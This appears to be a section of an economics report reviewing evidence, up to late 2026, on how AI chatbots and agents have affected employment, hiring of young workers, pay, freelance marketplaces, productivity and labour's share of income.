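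A second reply is that many new jobs do not come from technology. Autor and colleagues used a language model to sort new job titles and found that only about a third of the people in new work hold titles linked to technology. Others include drama therapists and conference planners, whose work grew because incomes and tastes changed. Customers may prefer a person for some of these jobs even if a machine could do them. But this work pays little more than older jobs, and customers who prefer a person may still choose a machine if it is far cheaper.

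Full automation in the race model depends on relative cost, so the cost of AI matters as well as its ability. The elementary-skills objection is therefore strongest for AI that is both general and cheap. As long as important skills remain beyond AI's ability or expensive to automate, new tasks can still raise labour demand, though the range of tasks that could do so gets narrower.

### New tasks in Danish workplaces

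The most detailed evidence on tasks that AI has already created comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, worked with the national statistics office to survey people in 11 occupations that AI chatbots are likely to affect early, including software developers, accountants, teachers, journalists and customer support workers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. The researchers linked the answers to monthly official records of pay, hours and occupation.

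About 43% of workers had employers who encouraged them to use chatbots, and 6% had employers who banned chatbots. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied their own version and offered training, 93% of workers had used one at work and 28% used one daily. Where employers did none of these things, 41% had used one and 7% used one daily.

Some users had also taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots, about 8% where the employer had done nothing to promote chatbots and about 17% where the employer had promoted them. Roughly two fifths of the AI-related tasks involved producing content with AI, such as prompting a chatbot for marketing copy. More than a third involved checking AI's output or making sure its use followed the rules, and about a quarter involved fitting AI into the workplace, for example by writing a company policy on it. Some people who had never used a chatbot also had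 new work. One in ten teachers who had never used one did, mostly because they had to deal with their students' use of AI.

None of this had a measurable effect on pay. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them to use the tools earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but they had already earned more before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how each group's earnings had changed since that date. Two years after the release, the average difference was close to zero, and the estimates rule out an effect larger than 2% in either direction. Hours did not change either. The result was the same for daily users, for people who said they saved more than an hour a day, and for people with new AI-related tasks. Nearly 98% of users said that chatbots had not affected their pay.

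Workplaces that encouraged chatbots changed their total hours by no more than 2%, and they did not hire fewer young people than other workplaces did. Employment of young workers fell in several of these occupations, as it did in the United States, but Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that chatbot adoption could explain at most about a quarter of the fall.

The one clear change in the official records was that chatbot users moved into new occupations more often, especially IT support and office work. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other employed Danes, but too few people moved to raise the average. People who change jobs often get a pay rise anyway, so AI may not have caused the whole difference.

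Humlum and Vestergaard think that firms are absorbing AI by rearranging work, and 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Displacement and reinstatement could therefore be cancelling out within existing jobs, or both could still be small. At the rates Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated for 1987 to 2017, two years of reinstatement would add only 0.7% to labour demand and two years of displacement would remove 1.4%. Both effects would be within the 2% limit.

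Like the regional studies of robots, this comparison would miss a change that affected everyone equally. Humlum and Vestergaard checked for such a change and found that the 11 occupations' share of the country's hours and earnings had stayed at about 20%. However, they studied the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, which could do much less work on their own than current AI agents.

In the task model, a firm adopts a new task because it lowers costs or improves the product, but some new tasks do neither. A teacher who spends an evening looking for AI-written homework is doing new work, but the school is not producing more education. Setting up AI systems is partly a one-off job. The need to check AI's output may last longer, but it will shrink if AI becomes more reliable or firms use other AI systems to do the checking.

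There is less evidence on whole occupations that AI has created. The title "artificial intelligence specialist" has been in the American index since 2000, but Autor and colleagues used editions only up to 2018, so their figures leave out any title that appeared with ChatGPT. Jobs with technology-linked titles added from 2000 to 2018 pay about 9% more than comparable older jobs, while the Danish workers who took on AI tasks within their existing jobs had no measurable gain in pay. New AI work may therefore raise pay mainly when it becomes a separate job that few people can do, as AI specialist did.

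## What AI has done to employment and hiring so far

Chatbots had no measurable effect on pay or hours in Danish workplaces up to late 2024. Evidence from elsewhere now runs to the middle of 2026 and covers more capable AI. So far AI has had little visible effect on total employment, and the evidence on the occupations it affects most is mixed. The signs of harm are clearest for beginners, though economists disagree about how much of it AI has caused. These results can differ because total employment can grow while an occupation shrinks, if the people who leave it find other work. An occupation can also stop hiring beginners without shrinking, if the people already in it stay.

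### Total employment

In August 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* using payroll records up to June 2026, and found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment at the firms in their sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The sample includes only firms that stayed in the data throughout, and these grew faster than the economy as a whole, so the figures probably overstate overall job growth.

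Employers mostly report that AI has had little effect on employment so far. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that about 20% of American firms use AI, based on a Census Bureau survey. Only 5% of firms reported any effect on employment, with as many gains as losses. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80% of executives said that their investments in AI had not yet changed their headcount or improved productivity.

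Companies that announce redundancies increasingly cite AI, but this is weak evidence that AI is replacing workers. Brookings, a research organisation in Washington, notes in a review that a chief executive would rather credit AI than admit to having hired too many people after the pandemic. Some firms also appear to be cutting staff to free up cash for AI investment, which reduces employment even if AI has not taken over any of the work.

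### How researchers measure exposure to AI

AI exposure is an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks AI could perform or speed up. The most common measure, which Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, is the share of tasks that a language model would let people do in half the time or less. A task counts as half a task if saving that much time requires extra software built on top of the model. If eight of an occupation's twenty tasks qualify with a chatbot alone and four more qualify with extra software, its exposure is (8 + 2) / 20, or 50%. Researchers usually divide occupations into five groups by this score, from least to most exposed.

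Other measures track what people actually use AI for. The Anthropic Economic Index counts how many conversations with Anthropic's model Claude relate to each occupation's tasks. Claude also classifies the conversations by whether it does the task for the person or helps them do it.

An occupation's potential exposure to AI can differ a lot from its actual use of AI. Brookings points out that several clerical occupations rank high on potential exposure but low on current use. Both kinds of measure also go out of date as AI improves, and neither can cover occupations that do not exist yet.

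We also can't infer from a high score whether demand for labour will rise or fall, because the score does not separate tools that complement workers from tools that displace them. Anthropic's classification is meant to separate the two, but it covers only one company's users and relies on an AI system to interpret their conversations.

The most serious fault in comparing more and less exposed occupations is that they differ in many ways besides exposure to AI. The more exposed occupations employ more graduates, pay more and suit remote work better. In the least exposed fifth, no occupation has more than 35% graduates among its workers. The comparison therefore also picks up the effects of anything else that has happened to office work since 2022.

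### Exposed occupations as a whole

Unemployment does not appear to have risen faster in the occupations most exposed to AI, which is where it should have risen fastest if AI were putting large numbers of people out of work. According to SIEPR, the unemployment rate rose by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations between 2022 and 2026, and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. SIEPR also cites Massenkoff and McCrory, who work at Anthropic and reported in March 2026 that unemployment had not risen faster among exposed workers. The Budget Lab at Yale found in October 2025 that employment in highly exposed occupations was fairly stable.

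Employment growth in occupations that involve a lot of coding has slowed but is still positive, and job adverts for software developers grew faster than other job adverts in the year to July 2026. According to Brookings, the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT's release at about the same pace as it did after the arrival of commercial computers in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996.

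However, unemployment rates by occupation are a poor guide to what has happened to beginners. Official surveys assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so these rates leave out graduates who have never had a job. The surveys also count someone who wanted to be a programmer but now works in a shop as employed.

A less reassuring estimate comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies job adverts, and RAISE US, a group that the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo helped to found. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think the shortfall comes from firms not hiring people rather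 than from layoffs.

The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for part of the gap. The estimate also assumes that the old trend would have continued for nearly seven years. If white-collar employment would have grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than that trend after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, those reasons explain the whole gap. The figure therefore shows that office employment has been weak but doesn't identify the cause.

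### Young workers in exposed occupations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million workers at American firms. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Payroll records are more reliable than online profiles and detailed enough to follow one age group in one kind of occupation. Job titles are missing for about 30% of the sample, and the researchers filled many of these gaps using the same worker's title in other months.

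Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. The first version of the study reported 13%, but it used a different method, which adjusted for changes affecting whole firms. Older workers show no comparable gap.

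Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the sample, and a little over half of them were in the exposed occupations when ChatGPT appeared. The shortfall is therefore only about 1% of all jobs in the sample, so it barely affects the totals.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Since 2022, both hiring and departures have slowed across all ages and kinds of occupation. Among young workers, hiring slowed more in exposed occupations than in others, while departures slowed at least as much.

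A cut in hiring shrinks a young age group quickly because its members grow out of it. If an occupation has 100 workers aged 22 to 25, about 25 of them turn 26 each year, so firms must hire 25 more to keep the number steady. If they hire only 20 a year, the group shrinks to 95 after one year and about 88 after three, with no dismissals and no effect on older workers.

A general slowdown in hiring, unrelated to AI, could also produce a gap between more and less exposed jobs, because exposed jobs more often require a degree. People tend to start them at 22 or later, while many people in less exposed jobs are already working by then. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked this by looking at exposed jobs that do not usually require a degree, and at workers aged 18 to 21. They found similar gaps in both, though the younger group is small and its numbers fluctuate.

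### Where AI replaces tasks and where it helps

If AI is responsible, the losses should be larger where people use it to do tasks for them (automating use) than where they use it for help (complementary use). Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this with Anthropic's classification of conversations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations where automating use was one standard deviation higher. The gap was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero after 40. Complementary use had no clear link to young workers' employment growth, but employment of workers over 40 grew about 2 points more where it was common. Results with more recent data on AI use are similar for automating use and less consistent for complementary use.

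AI may be better at replacing codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks and written procedures, than tacit knowledge, which they gain through practice. Beginners have mostly codified knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but the link is no longer statistically clear after allowing for education. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, and that link remains statistically clear after allowing for education.

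The decline among exposed young workers was also sharpest in the American states that use Claude most, where it was about 19% for the most exposed fifth of occupations. These states may have other things in common, such as a large technology industry.

### Interest rates and other explanations

The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates sharply in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive, so firms postpone expansion and hire less. According to Brookings, Iscenko and Curto Millet found in a 2026 study that job adverts fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. They argue that the timing fits the rise in interest rates better than AI. Frank and colleagues found much the same.

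The payroll data also show trends that began before ChatGPT. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall only reversed the pandemic boom and were complete by November 2022, and the other 17 have come since.

The gap kept widening after interest rates peaked and as they fell, which suggests that rates were not the main cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also checked whether the occupations most sensitive to interest rates lost more young workers, but allowing for this made almost no difference. Those occupations, such as ones in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. However, the measure of sensitivity they used dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how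 rates affect office work.

The table shows how many percentage points lower employment growth was for workers aged 22 to 25 in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026. The first column covers firms that have been in the data since 2018, and the second covers firms that have been in it since 2021.

| What the comparison allows for | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
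|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Allowing for education makes the most difference, shrinking the gap by half or more, with a margin of error wide enough to include zero. If graduates' occupations have done badly because the pandemic disrupted students' education, or because demand for graduates fell for some other reason unrelated to AI, the lower figures are better estimates of the effect of AI. But AI may be hurting these occupations because it is good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's effect.

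Researchers also disagree about how far remote work explains the link between AI exposure and hiring. Firms may prefer experienced staff for remote jobs because beginners learn less away from their colleagues. In a 2026 study, Lambert and Schindler found that the link became much weaker once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on payroll data and did not get that result. They think the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job adverts.

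### Payroll records and national surveys

The shortfall is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, the shortfall for young workers in the most exposed occupations was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large annual Census Bureau survey. Allowing for its margin of error, the survey estimate ranges from a shortfall of 5.5 points to a gain of 1.1.

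In professional, information and financial services, the shortfalls in the two sources are similar, at 23.1 points in the payroll data and 21.3 in the survey. The sources differ mostly in education, health and public administration, where the payroll data show a shortfall of 7.4 points but the survey shows exposed occupations growing 24.5 points faster than the least exposed ones. Part of the difference arises because the Census Bureau changed how it estimates immigration, and therefore how it weights the survey's answers. Without the weights, the overall shortfall in the survey is 4.7 points.

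The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and jobs exposed to AI. Young people whom large firms no longer hire may have found similar work at smaller or newer firms outside the sample, in which case the payroll data overstate the loss.

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of their revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that they cannot say how much of the gap AI has caused, and that the estimates which adjust for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to the details of the method. But Tucker found a similar pattern by age and industry in government employment records. The ifo Institute in Munich also reports, in *AI and the Labor Market* (2026), that employment of people starting their careers is falling in highly exposed occupations while overall employment is stable.

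Together, these comparisons make it likely that beginners in exposed office jobs have fallen behind. But the comparisons can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that affects these jobs, so evidence on cause has to come from comparing firms that adopted AI at different times or not at all.

### Comparing firms that adopt AI with firms that do not

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used the CVs of 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its work. After adoption, junior employment at these firms fell sharply compared with that at other firms, while senior employment hardly changed.

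Firms that adopt AI are not typical, though. Raymond and Dillon, in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found that early adopters of GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code and answers programmers' questions, were already hiring more people each month before it came out. They were also larger, with more technical staff and a smaller share of juniors. They might have kept growing without AI. The same problem affects a finding that SIEPR cites, that employment grew by 10% in the two years after firms adopted AI.

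Raymond and Dillon got around this by using the timing of contract reviews. Large companies review their contracts with GitHub, which stores and manages their code, on a fixed schedule. A review is an easy time to add a new product because lawyers, security staff and buyers are already meeting. Companies had set these schedules before Copilot existed, so those with early reviews were more likely to get the tool early for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

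Raymond and Dillon compared 5,414 large firms that together employ 38% of American programmers. A year after its review, a firm was 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than a firm still waiting for review, and its monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. The review changed the decision about Copilot at only about one firm in five, so the effect on those firms must have been several times larger. Raymond and Dillon estimate that quarterly technical hiring at those firms fell by 29%, from about 55 people to 39.

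Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40% at these firms, and hiring of experienced engineers did not change. People hired into the experienced roles had about 1.3 more years of experience than before. The review schedule had no effect on hiring before Copilot came out, or on hiring of accountants and other non-technical staff afterwards, so budget cuts that happened to coincide with the reviews are unlikely to explain the drop.

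This is the strongest evidence that AI has reduced the hiring of beginners, but it covers one tool, large companies and only the first year after a review. The number of technical staff did not change in that time, because the missing hires were less than 0.2% of the average firm's workforce each quarter. The data end in June 2025, before most firms had AI agents. Microsoft owns GitHub and employs Dillon, but a finding that its product reduces hiring does not obviously promote it.

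Raymond and Dillon's data also support part of the interest-rate argument. At firms that never adopted Copilot, monthly hiring fell by a third between January 2022 and December 2024, from 2.7% to 1.8% of staff. They calculate that such general conditions explain at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022. Some of the gap between more and less exposed occupations may therefore have little to do with AI, even though AI has affected junior programmers.

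### Evidence from 41 countries

A firm's share of junior employees can fall because it cuts junior jobs or because it adds senior ones. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, tried to distinguish these causes using 1.25 billion job adverts and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They identified companies that use generative AI by their job adverts, then compared those companies' foreign branches with similar branches of other companies. A parent company's decision to adopt AI is unlikely to depend on the job market around one foreign branch. But if the parent was reorganising its workforce worldwide for some other reason, the effects on its branches could be mistaken for effects of AI.

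The junior share of the workforce fell at the branches of companies that adopted AI, mainly because senior employment grew. Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026) reports that senior employment rose 6.7% over five years and junior employment fell 3%, while the junior share fell by 1.9 percentage points. A branch with 100 seniors and 100 juniors would end up with about 107 seniors and 97 juniors, a larger workforce in total. Growth in senior jobs accounts for about two thirds of the change in the ratio of seniors to juniors.

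Chandar and Klein Teeselink's model divides the change in demand for each group into a productivity effect, which is the same for everyone at the firm, and a change in the tasks the group performs. If the productivity effect were 2%, for example, the 3% fall for juniors would mean that changes in their tasks had reduced demand for them by about 5%, while changes in seniors' tasks had raised demand for seniors by nearly 5%. They find signs of a modest productivity effect, but describe this evidence as only suggestive.

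They also find that senior employment moved towards occupations exposed to AI, while junior employment may have moved away from them. According to Business Standard, the junior losses were somewhat larger in richer and more digitised economies. This fits Autor and Thompson's argument that the same tool can take over the routine part of a senior worker's job and the expert part of a junior worker's.

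These results differ on whether senior workers gain. Hosseini and Lichtinger found little change in senior employment, and Raymond and Dillon found no change in the hiring of experienced engineers. All three studies found that the balance shifted away from juniors, so that conclusion is firmer.

Like the study by Hampole and colleagues, these studies do not measure the effect on the whole economy. The total loss could be larger than their estimates, because they leave out losses at rival firms, or smaller, because juniors whom one firm does not hire may find jobs at another.

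### AI agents and job adverts

An AI agent carries out a job in several steps, using software tools along the way. Most of the evidence so far comes from a time when agents were rare. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026), the first economy-wide study of agents, uses data from OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to hundreds of AI models. OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's use of such models, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The study counts tokens as agentic if the model's response ended with a call to an outside tool, such as a request to run code or search a database. Agentic tokens rose from 8.5% of the total in September 2025 to 76.8% a year later.

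Few companies publish how much they use agents, so the researchers estimated each firm's exposure from its share price. The steps are as follows:

- For each week, measure how fast the total number of agentic tokens grew.
- Compare this with the firm's share return in the same week, over 26 weeks, allowing for movements in the stock market as a whole.
- Take the slope of the relationship, which they call the firm's agentic beta.

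A firm has a high beta if its shares tend to do better than expected in weeks when the use of agents grows unusually fast. Healthcare shares tended to do worse in such weeks, returning about 0.5% less when agent use grew one standard deviation faster. The idea is that investors together know a lot about which firms agents will affect, and that share prices reflect this before company reports do. As a check, the researchers looked at firms' later official filings. About 5.5% of firms mentioned AI agents in them over a six-month period, and the chance was 1.4 percentage points higher for firms with a beta one standard deviation above average.

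They then matched 1,784 listed companies to 34.8 million job adverts. Firms whose beta was one standard deviation higher had 2.1% lower growth in adverts over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine months. Exposure to AI use in general made no clear difference once they allowed for exposure to agents.

A high beta and a cut in hiring could share a cause. For example, a firm might plan to shrink its workforce, and investors might approve. To address this, the researchers used the release of Anthropic's Claude Code 2.0 on 29 September 2025, which made agents considerably more capable. They fixed each firm's beta at its value just before the release and compared how firms' job adverts changed afterwards. Firms with high and low betas had similar trends in the months before. In the six months after, growth in adverts was 4.7% lower for each standard deviation increase in beta, or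 about 95 fewer adverts out of 2,000 at the average firm.

The fall in adverts was concentrated in junior and middle-ranking jobs. After controlling for exposure to AI in general, growth in adverts for non-senior jobs was 4.5% lower for each standard deviation of beta, while adverts for senior jobs hardly changed. Adverts that asked for at least six years of experience did not fall, and neither did adverts that expected the worker to use AI tools, though these are only about 2% of all adverts.

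The comparison establishes cause only if firms with high and low betas would have followed similar paths without the release. Their similar trends beforehand support this but do not prove it, because something else in late 2025 may have affected the same firms. The beta is also an indirect measure, since it can be high because a firm sells AI rather than because it uses AI in place of staff, although the researchers compare firms within the same industry. It is estimated over only 26 weeks before the release, and that period includes April 2025, when new American tariffs shook share prices, so some betas may partly reflect how well firms recovered from that. The main results hold for periods of 20 to 34 weeks, and the shortest of these starts after the worst of the turmoil.

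Job adverts are an imperfect measure of employment, because firms can fill posts without advertising or advertise posts that they never fill. SIEPR cites Federal Reserve research, published in March 2026, that found no sign that adopting AI had reduced firms' job adverts. This conflicts less than it seems to with the findings of Borri and colleagues, because the Federal Reserve's researchers looked at firms that had adopted AI of any kind, and Borri and colleagues also found little effect from AI in general. The use of agents began to grow rapidly only at the end of 2025, so their effect on jobs may not yet show in employment data.

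## Pay, productivity and labour's share of income

Firms can cut job adverts within months of adopting a new tool, but pay usually takes much longer to adjust. In the American payroll records, employment of young workers in jobs exposed to AI fell while, as Stevens notes, pay changed little. Steady pay could mean that an hour of work is worth as much as before. It could also mean that the value of work has fallen but pay has not yet adjusted, or that the fall does not show up in average pay.

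### Why pay reacts late

Most employers review pay once a year, and some fix it for longer by contract. They are also reluctant to cut it. For *Why Wages Don't Fall During a Recession* (1999), the economist Truman Bewley interviewed more than 300 managers, union leaders and recruiters in the north-eastern United States. Managers told him that pay cuts damage morale and drive away good staff.

Firms can still lower real pay by freezing wages while prices rise. Suppose AI reduces the value of an hour's work by 6%. A pay freeze would cut real pay by the same amount in about two years if inflation is 3% a year, or about six years if it is 1%. Until then, an hour's work costs the firm more than the value it adds, so the firm has a reason not to replace people who leave.

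Changes in who has a job can hide the fall in pay for even longer. Suppose a firm employs six experienced people at 30 an hour and four beginners at 18, so average pay is 25.20 an hour. Demand falls, two beginners leave and the firm does not replace them. Later it cuts everyone's pay by 3%. Average pay is now 26.19 an hour, higher than at the start, even though everyone still at the firm earns less per hour.

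| | Experienced staff | Beginners | Average hourly pay | Total pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 at 30.00 | 4 at 18.00 | 25.20 | 252 |
| Two beginners leave | 6 at 30.00 | 2 at 18.00 | 27.00 | 216 |
| Pay falls by 3% | 6 at 29.10 | 2 at 17.46 | 26.19 | 210 |

Average pay is 4% higher than at the start, although every remaining worker has taken a pay cut and total pay is 17% lower. Something similar happened in the United States in April 2020, when the pandemic closed restaurants and shops. Employers cut about 20 million jobs, many of them low-paid, and average hourly pay rose by nearly 5% in a month.

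Researchers can avoid the problem by following the same people over time, as the Danish study of chatbots did, or by holding the mix of workers fixed. If the example keeps six experienced people and four beginners throughout, average pay falls from 25.20 to 24.44. Averages for a whole industry or occupation lack this correction.

### Pay in exposed industries and occupations

In February 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas published an analysis of pay since ChatGPT's release. Davis, in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, found that the industries most exposed to AI had lost jobs while their average pay grew faster than the national average:

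| Change since autumn 2022 | Employment | Average weekly pay, before inflation |
|---|---|---|
| All industries | +2.5% | +7.5% |
| Most exposed tenth of industries | −1% | +8.5% |
| Computer systems design | −5% | +16.7% |

The changing mix of workers probably explains only part of this. If the 5% of jobs that disappeared from computer systems design had paid half the industry's average, losing them would have raised average pay by 2.6%, compared with the industry's lead of about 9 points over the national average. The mix could explain more if firms also replaced beginners with experienced workers.

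Davis also compared 205 occupations and found a link between exposure to AI and pay growth only after allowing for each occupation's experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn beginners. The premium is below 10% for fast-food cooks and above 100% for lawyers and credit analysts, with a median of 40%. In occupations with no premium, pay grew 0.28 percentage points a year more slowly when exposure was one standard deviation higher. In occupations with premiums near the top of the range, it grew about 0.2 points faster. Davis concludes that AI replaces knowledge people learn from books and complements knowledge they gain on the job.

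Hiring fewer beginners could produce the same pattern. This leaves average pay unchanged where experienced people earn no more than beginners. But where experienced people earn twice as much and make up half the workforce, losing 4 beginners for every 100 workers raises average pay by about 1.4%, roughly the whole gap between the two ends of Davis's range over three years. The analysis is therefore weak evidence that AI has raised any particular experienced worker's pay.

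*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, uses a measure of exposure based on 200,000 conversations with Microsoft Copilot. Between 2019 and 2024, average pay rose by 21.7% in the 38 occupations where AI was most applicable and by about 25% in the 35 where it was least applicable. Up to 2022, pay rose by about 13% in the first group and about 4% in the second. From then until 2024, it rose by about 7% in the first group and 21% in the second.

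That looks like the wage effect missing from Davis's data, but the second group's average pay is a poor guide to what its workers earn. It was $70,363 in 2024, even though the group includes many cleaners and dishwashers, so the average seems to count every occupation equally. A few thousand dental and oral surgeons would then weigh as much as hundreds of thousands of cleaners.

Individual occupations show how little pay can reveal about demand:

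| Occupation, 2019–2024 | Employment | Average pay, before inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | −51% | +22% |
| Switchboard operators | −47% | +28% |
| Statistical assistants | −40% | +7% |
| Proofreaders | −33% | +22% |
| Interpreters and translators | −9% | +14% |
| Personal financial advisers | +29% | +34% |

Telemarketing lost half its jobs, yet telemarketers' pay grew as fast as the average for occupations that an older, widely used forecast had rated safe from automation. Broady and colleagues suggest that job losses may have left a more experienced workforce, and that some employers raised pay to fill unattractive jobs. Pay for translators and statistical assistants grew more slowly than that average. All these figures start before the pandemic, and much of the decline in telephone work predates chatbots.

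If AI is lowering the value of beginners' work, the effect should appear first in their starting pay, because firms can offer newcomers less without cutting anyone's pay. In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, a Dallas Fed study of Texas, Dodini and Smith compared occupations in the same industry. They found that adverts had fallen about 8% further by early 2025 for occupations in which AI could automate ten percentage points more of the tasks. They estimate that this reduced all online job adverts in Texas by 2.6% in 2025. They also report effects on recent graduates' employment and earnings in state records, but not the size of those effects.

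### Freelance platforms as a test

On online freelance marketplaces, clients hire for one project at a time and each contract sets a new price, so a fall in the value of a task should reach earnings within months. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* describes a study of one such marketplace, Upwork, by Hui, Reshef and Zhou. They compared freelancers in exposed work, such as copyediting, with freelancers in less exposed work, such as data entry, before and after ChatGPT's release. Over the next six to eight months, the exposed group's monthly contracts fell by about 2% and their earnings by about 5%. So earnings per contract fell by about 3%, which means prices dropped or projects shrank. Graphic designers had losses of the same size after image generators appeared in 2022.

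Other studies measure how much work clients offered. Demirci and colleagues (2025) found that posts for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% relative to manual-intensive work within eight months of ChatGPT's release, according to *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026). Posts for image work fell by 17%. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand for writing and translation fell by 20% to 50% across the studies they reviewed. Teutloff and colleagues (2025) found that demand fell most for short jobs, according to *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). They also found that demand for skilled freelancers rose in work that AI complements, such as machine learning, while demand for novices fell.

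In *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) explain why earnings can fall further than the number of jobs. Using every job post and bid on a large platform from September 2021 to August 2023, they found that demand in exposed fields fell by more than the supply of freelancers, so each job attracted more bids. Programming became especially crowded because ChatGPT made it easier for other freelancers to write code, and programming jobs paid about $345 on average, compared with $239 for other jobs. Those who moved into programming were mostly the more successful freelancers, and they earned more as a result. AI therefore reduced demand for programmers while increasing the number of people who could do the work.

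The most recent evidence on how clients choose freelancers comes from Siddiq and Zhang (2026), *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, which followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts up to March 2026. They trained a model to predict how many contracts each person would win from their hourly rate and profile (education, experience and client reviews). After ChatGPT's release, the profile's importance to the prediction fell by about 7.8% in the most exposed fields relative to unexposed ones, while the importance of price rose by about 1.1%. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers, and the shift has grown over time.

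Siddiq and Zhang report that freelancers' posted hourly rates are fairly stable, but average prices can still fall if clients switch to cheaper freelancers. If five contracts go to freelancers who charge 60 an hour and five to freelancers who charge 30, the average is 45. Moving one of the higher-priced contracts to a freelancer who charges 30 lowers the average to 42, although nobody has changed their rate. Within a firm, losing lower-paid beginners raises average pay.

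Siddiq and Zhang collected the profiles and rates only once, in March 2026, so they miss anyone who had closed their account and cannot measure how individual rates changed. Their main result agrees with that of Hui and colleagues, who found that freelancers with the best records lost the most. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work*, a summary of that study, states that each extra 1% of past earnings meant a further 1.7% fall in monthly income. That can't hold very widely, since someone who had earned 20% more would lose about a third of their income, but the average loss was 5%.

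Among employees, by contrast, the experienced seem to have held up best. One likely reason is that employers pay them partly for knowing the firm, its customers and what tends to go wrong. A freelancer's client who orders a product description buys only the text, and AI has narrowed the difference between a good writer's text and a beginner's. Freelance earnings may therefore be a poor guide to what will happen to employees' pay.

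Demand has held up better for some kinds of freelance work than for others. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a joint report from OpenAI and Upwork, found that posts for content writing fell more than twice as fast as all Upwork posts between early 2023 and early 2025. Coding has no single trend. In the year to the first half of 2026, web development's share of all posts fell by 2 percentage points while mobile development's rose by 2.3. Clients offered budgets about 52% higher for AI-related projects than for other projects of the same type posted in the same month. These are advertised budgets, and the AI-related projects are often broader, so hourly pay may not be 52% higher. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the view that AI creates work for freelancers.

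### Productivity and the labour share in 2026

The latest official American figures are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 8 December. They cover businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026:

| | Quarterly change, at an annual rate | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | +4.9% | +2.4% |
| Hours worked | 0.0% | +0.2% |
| Hourly pay and benefits, after inflation | +1.0% | +0.7% |

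Labour's share of output was 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. A month earlier the Bureau of Labor Statistics had put the share at 53.0% and productivity growth at 3.6%, so a single quarter's figures can be revised considerably. Output per hour has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019. The average since 1947 is 2.2%, so growth has returned to normal after a poor decade.

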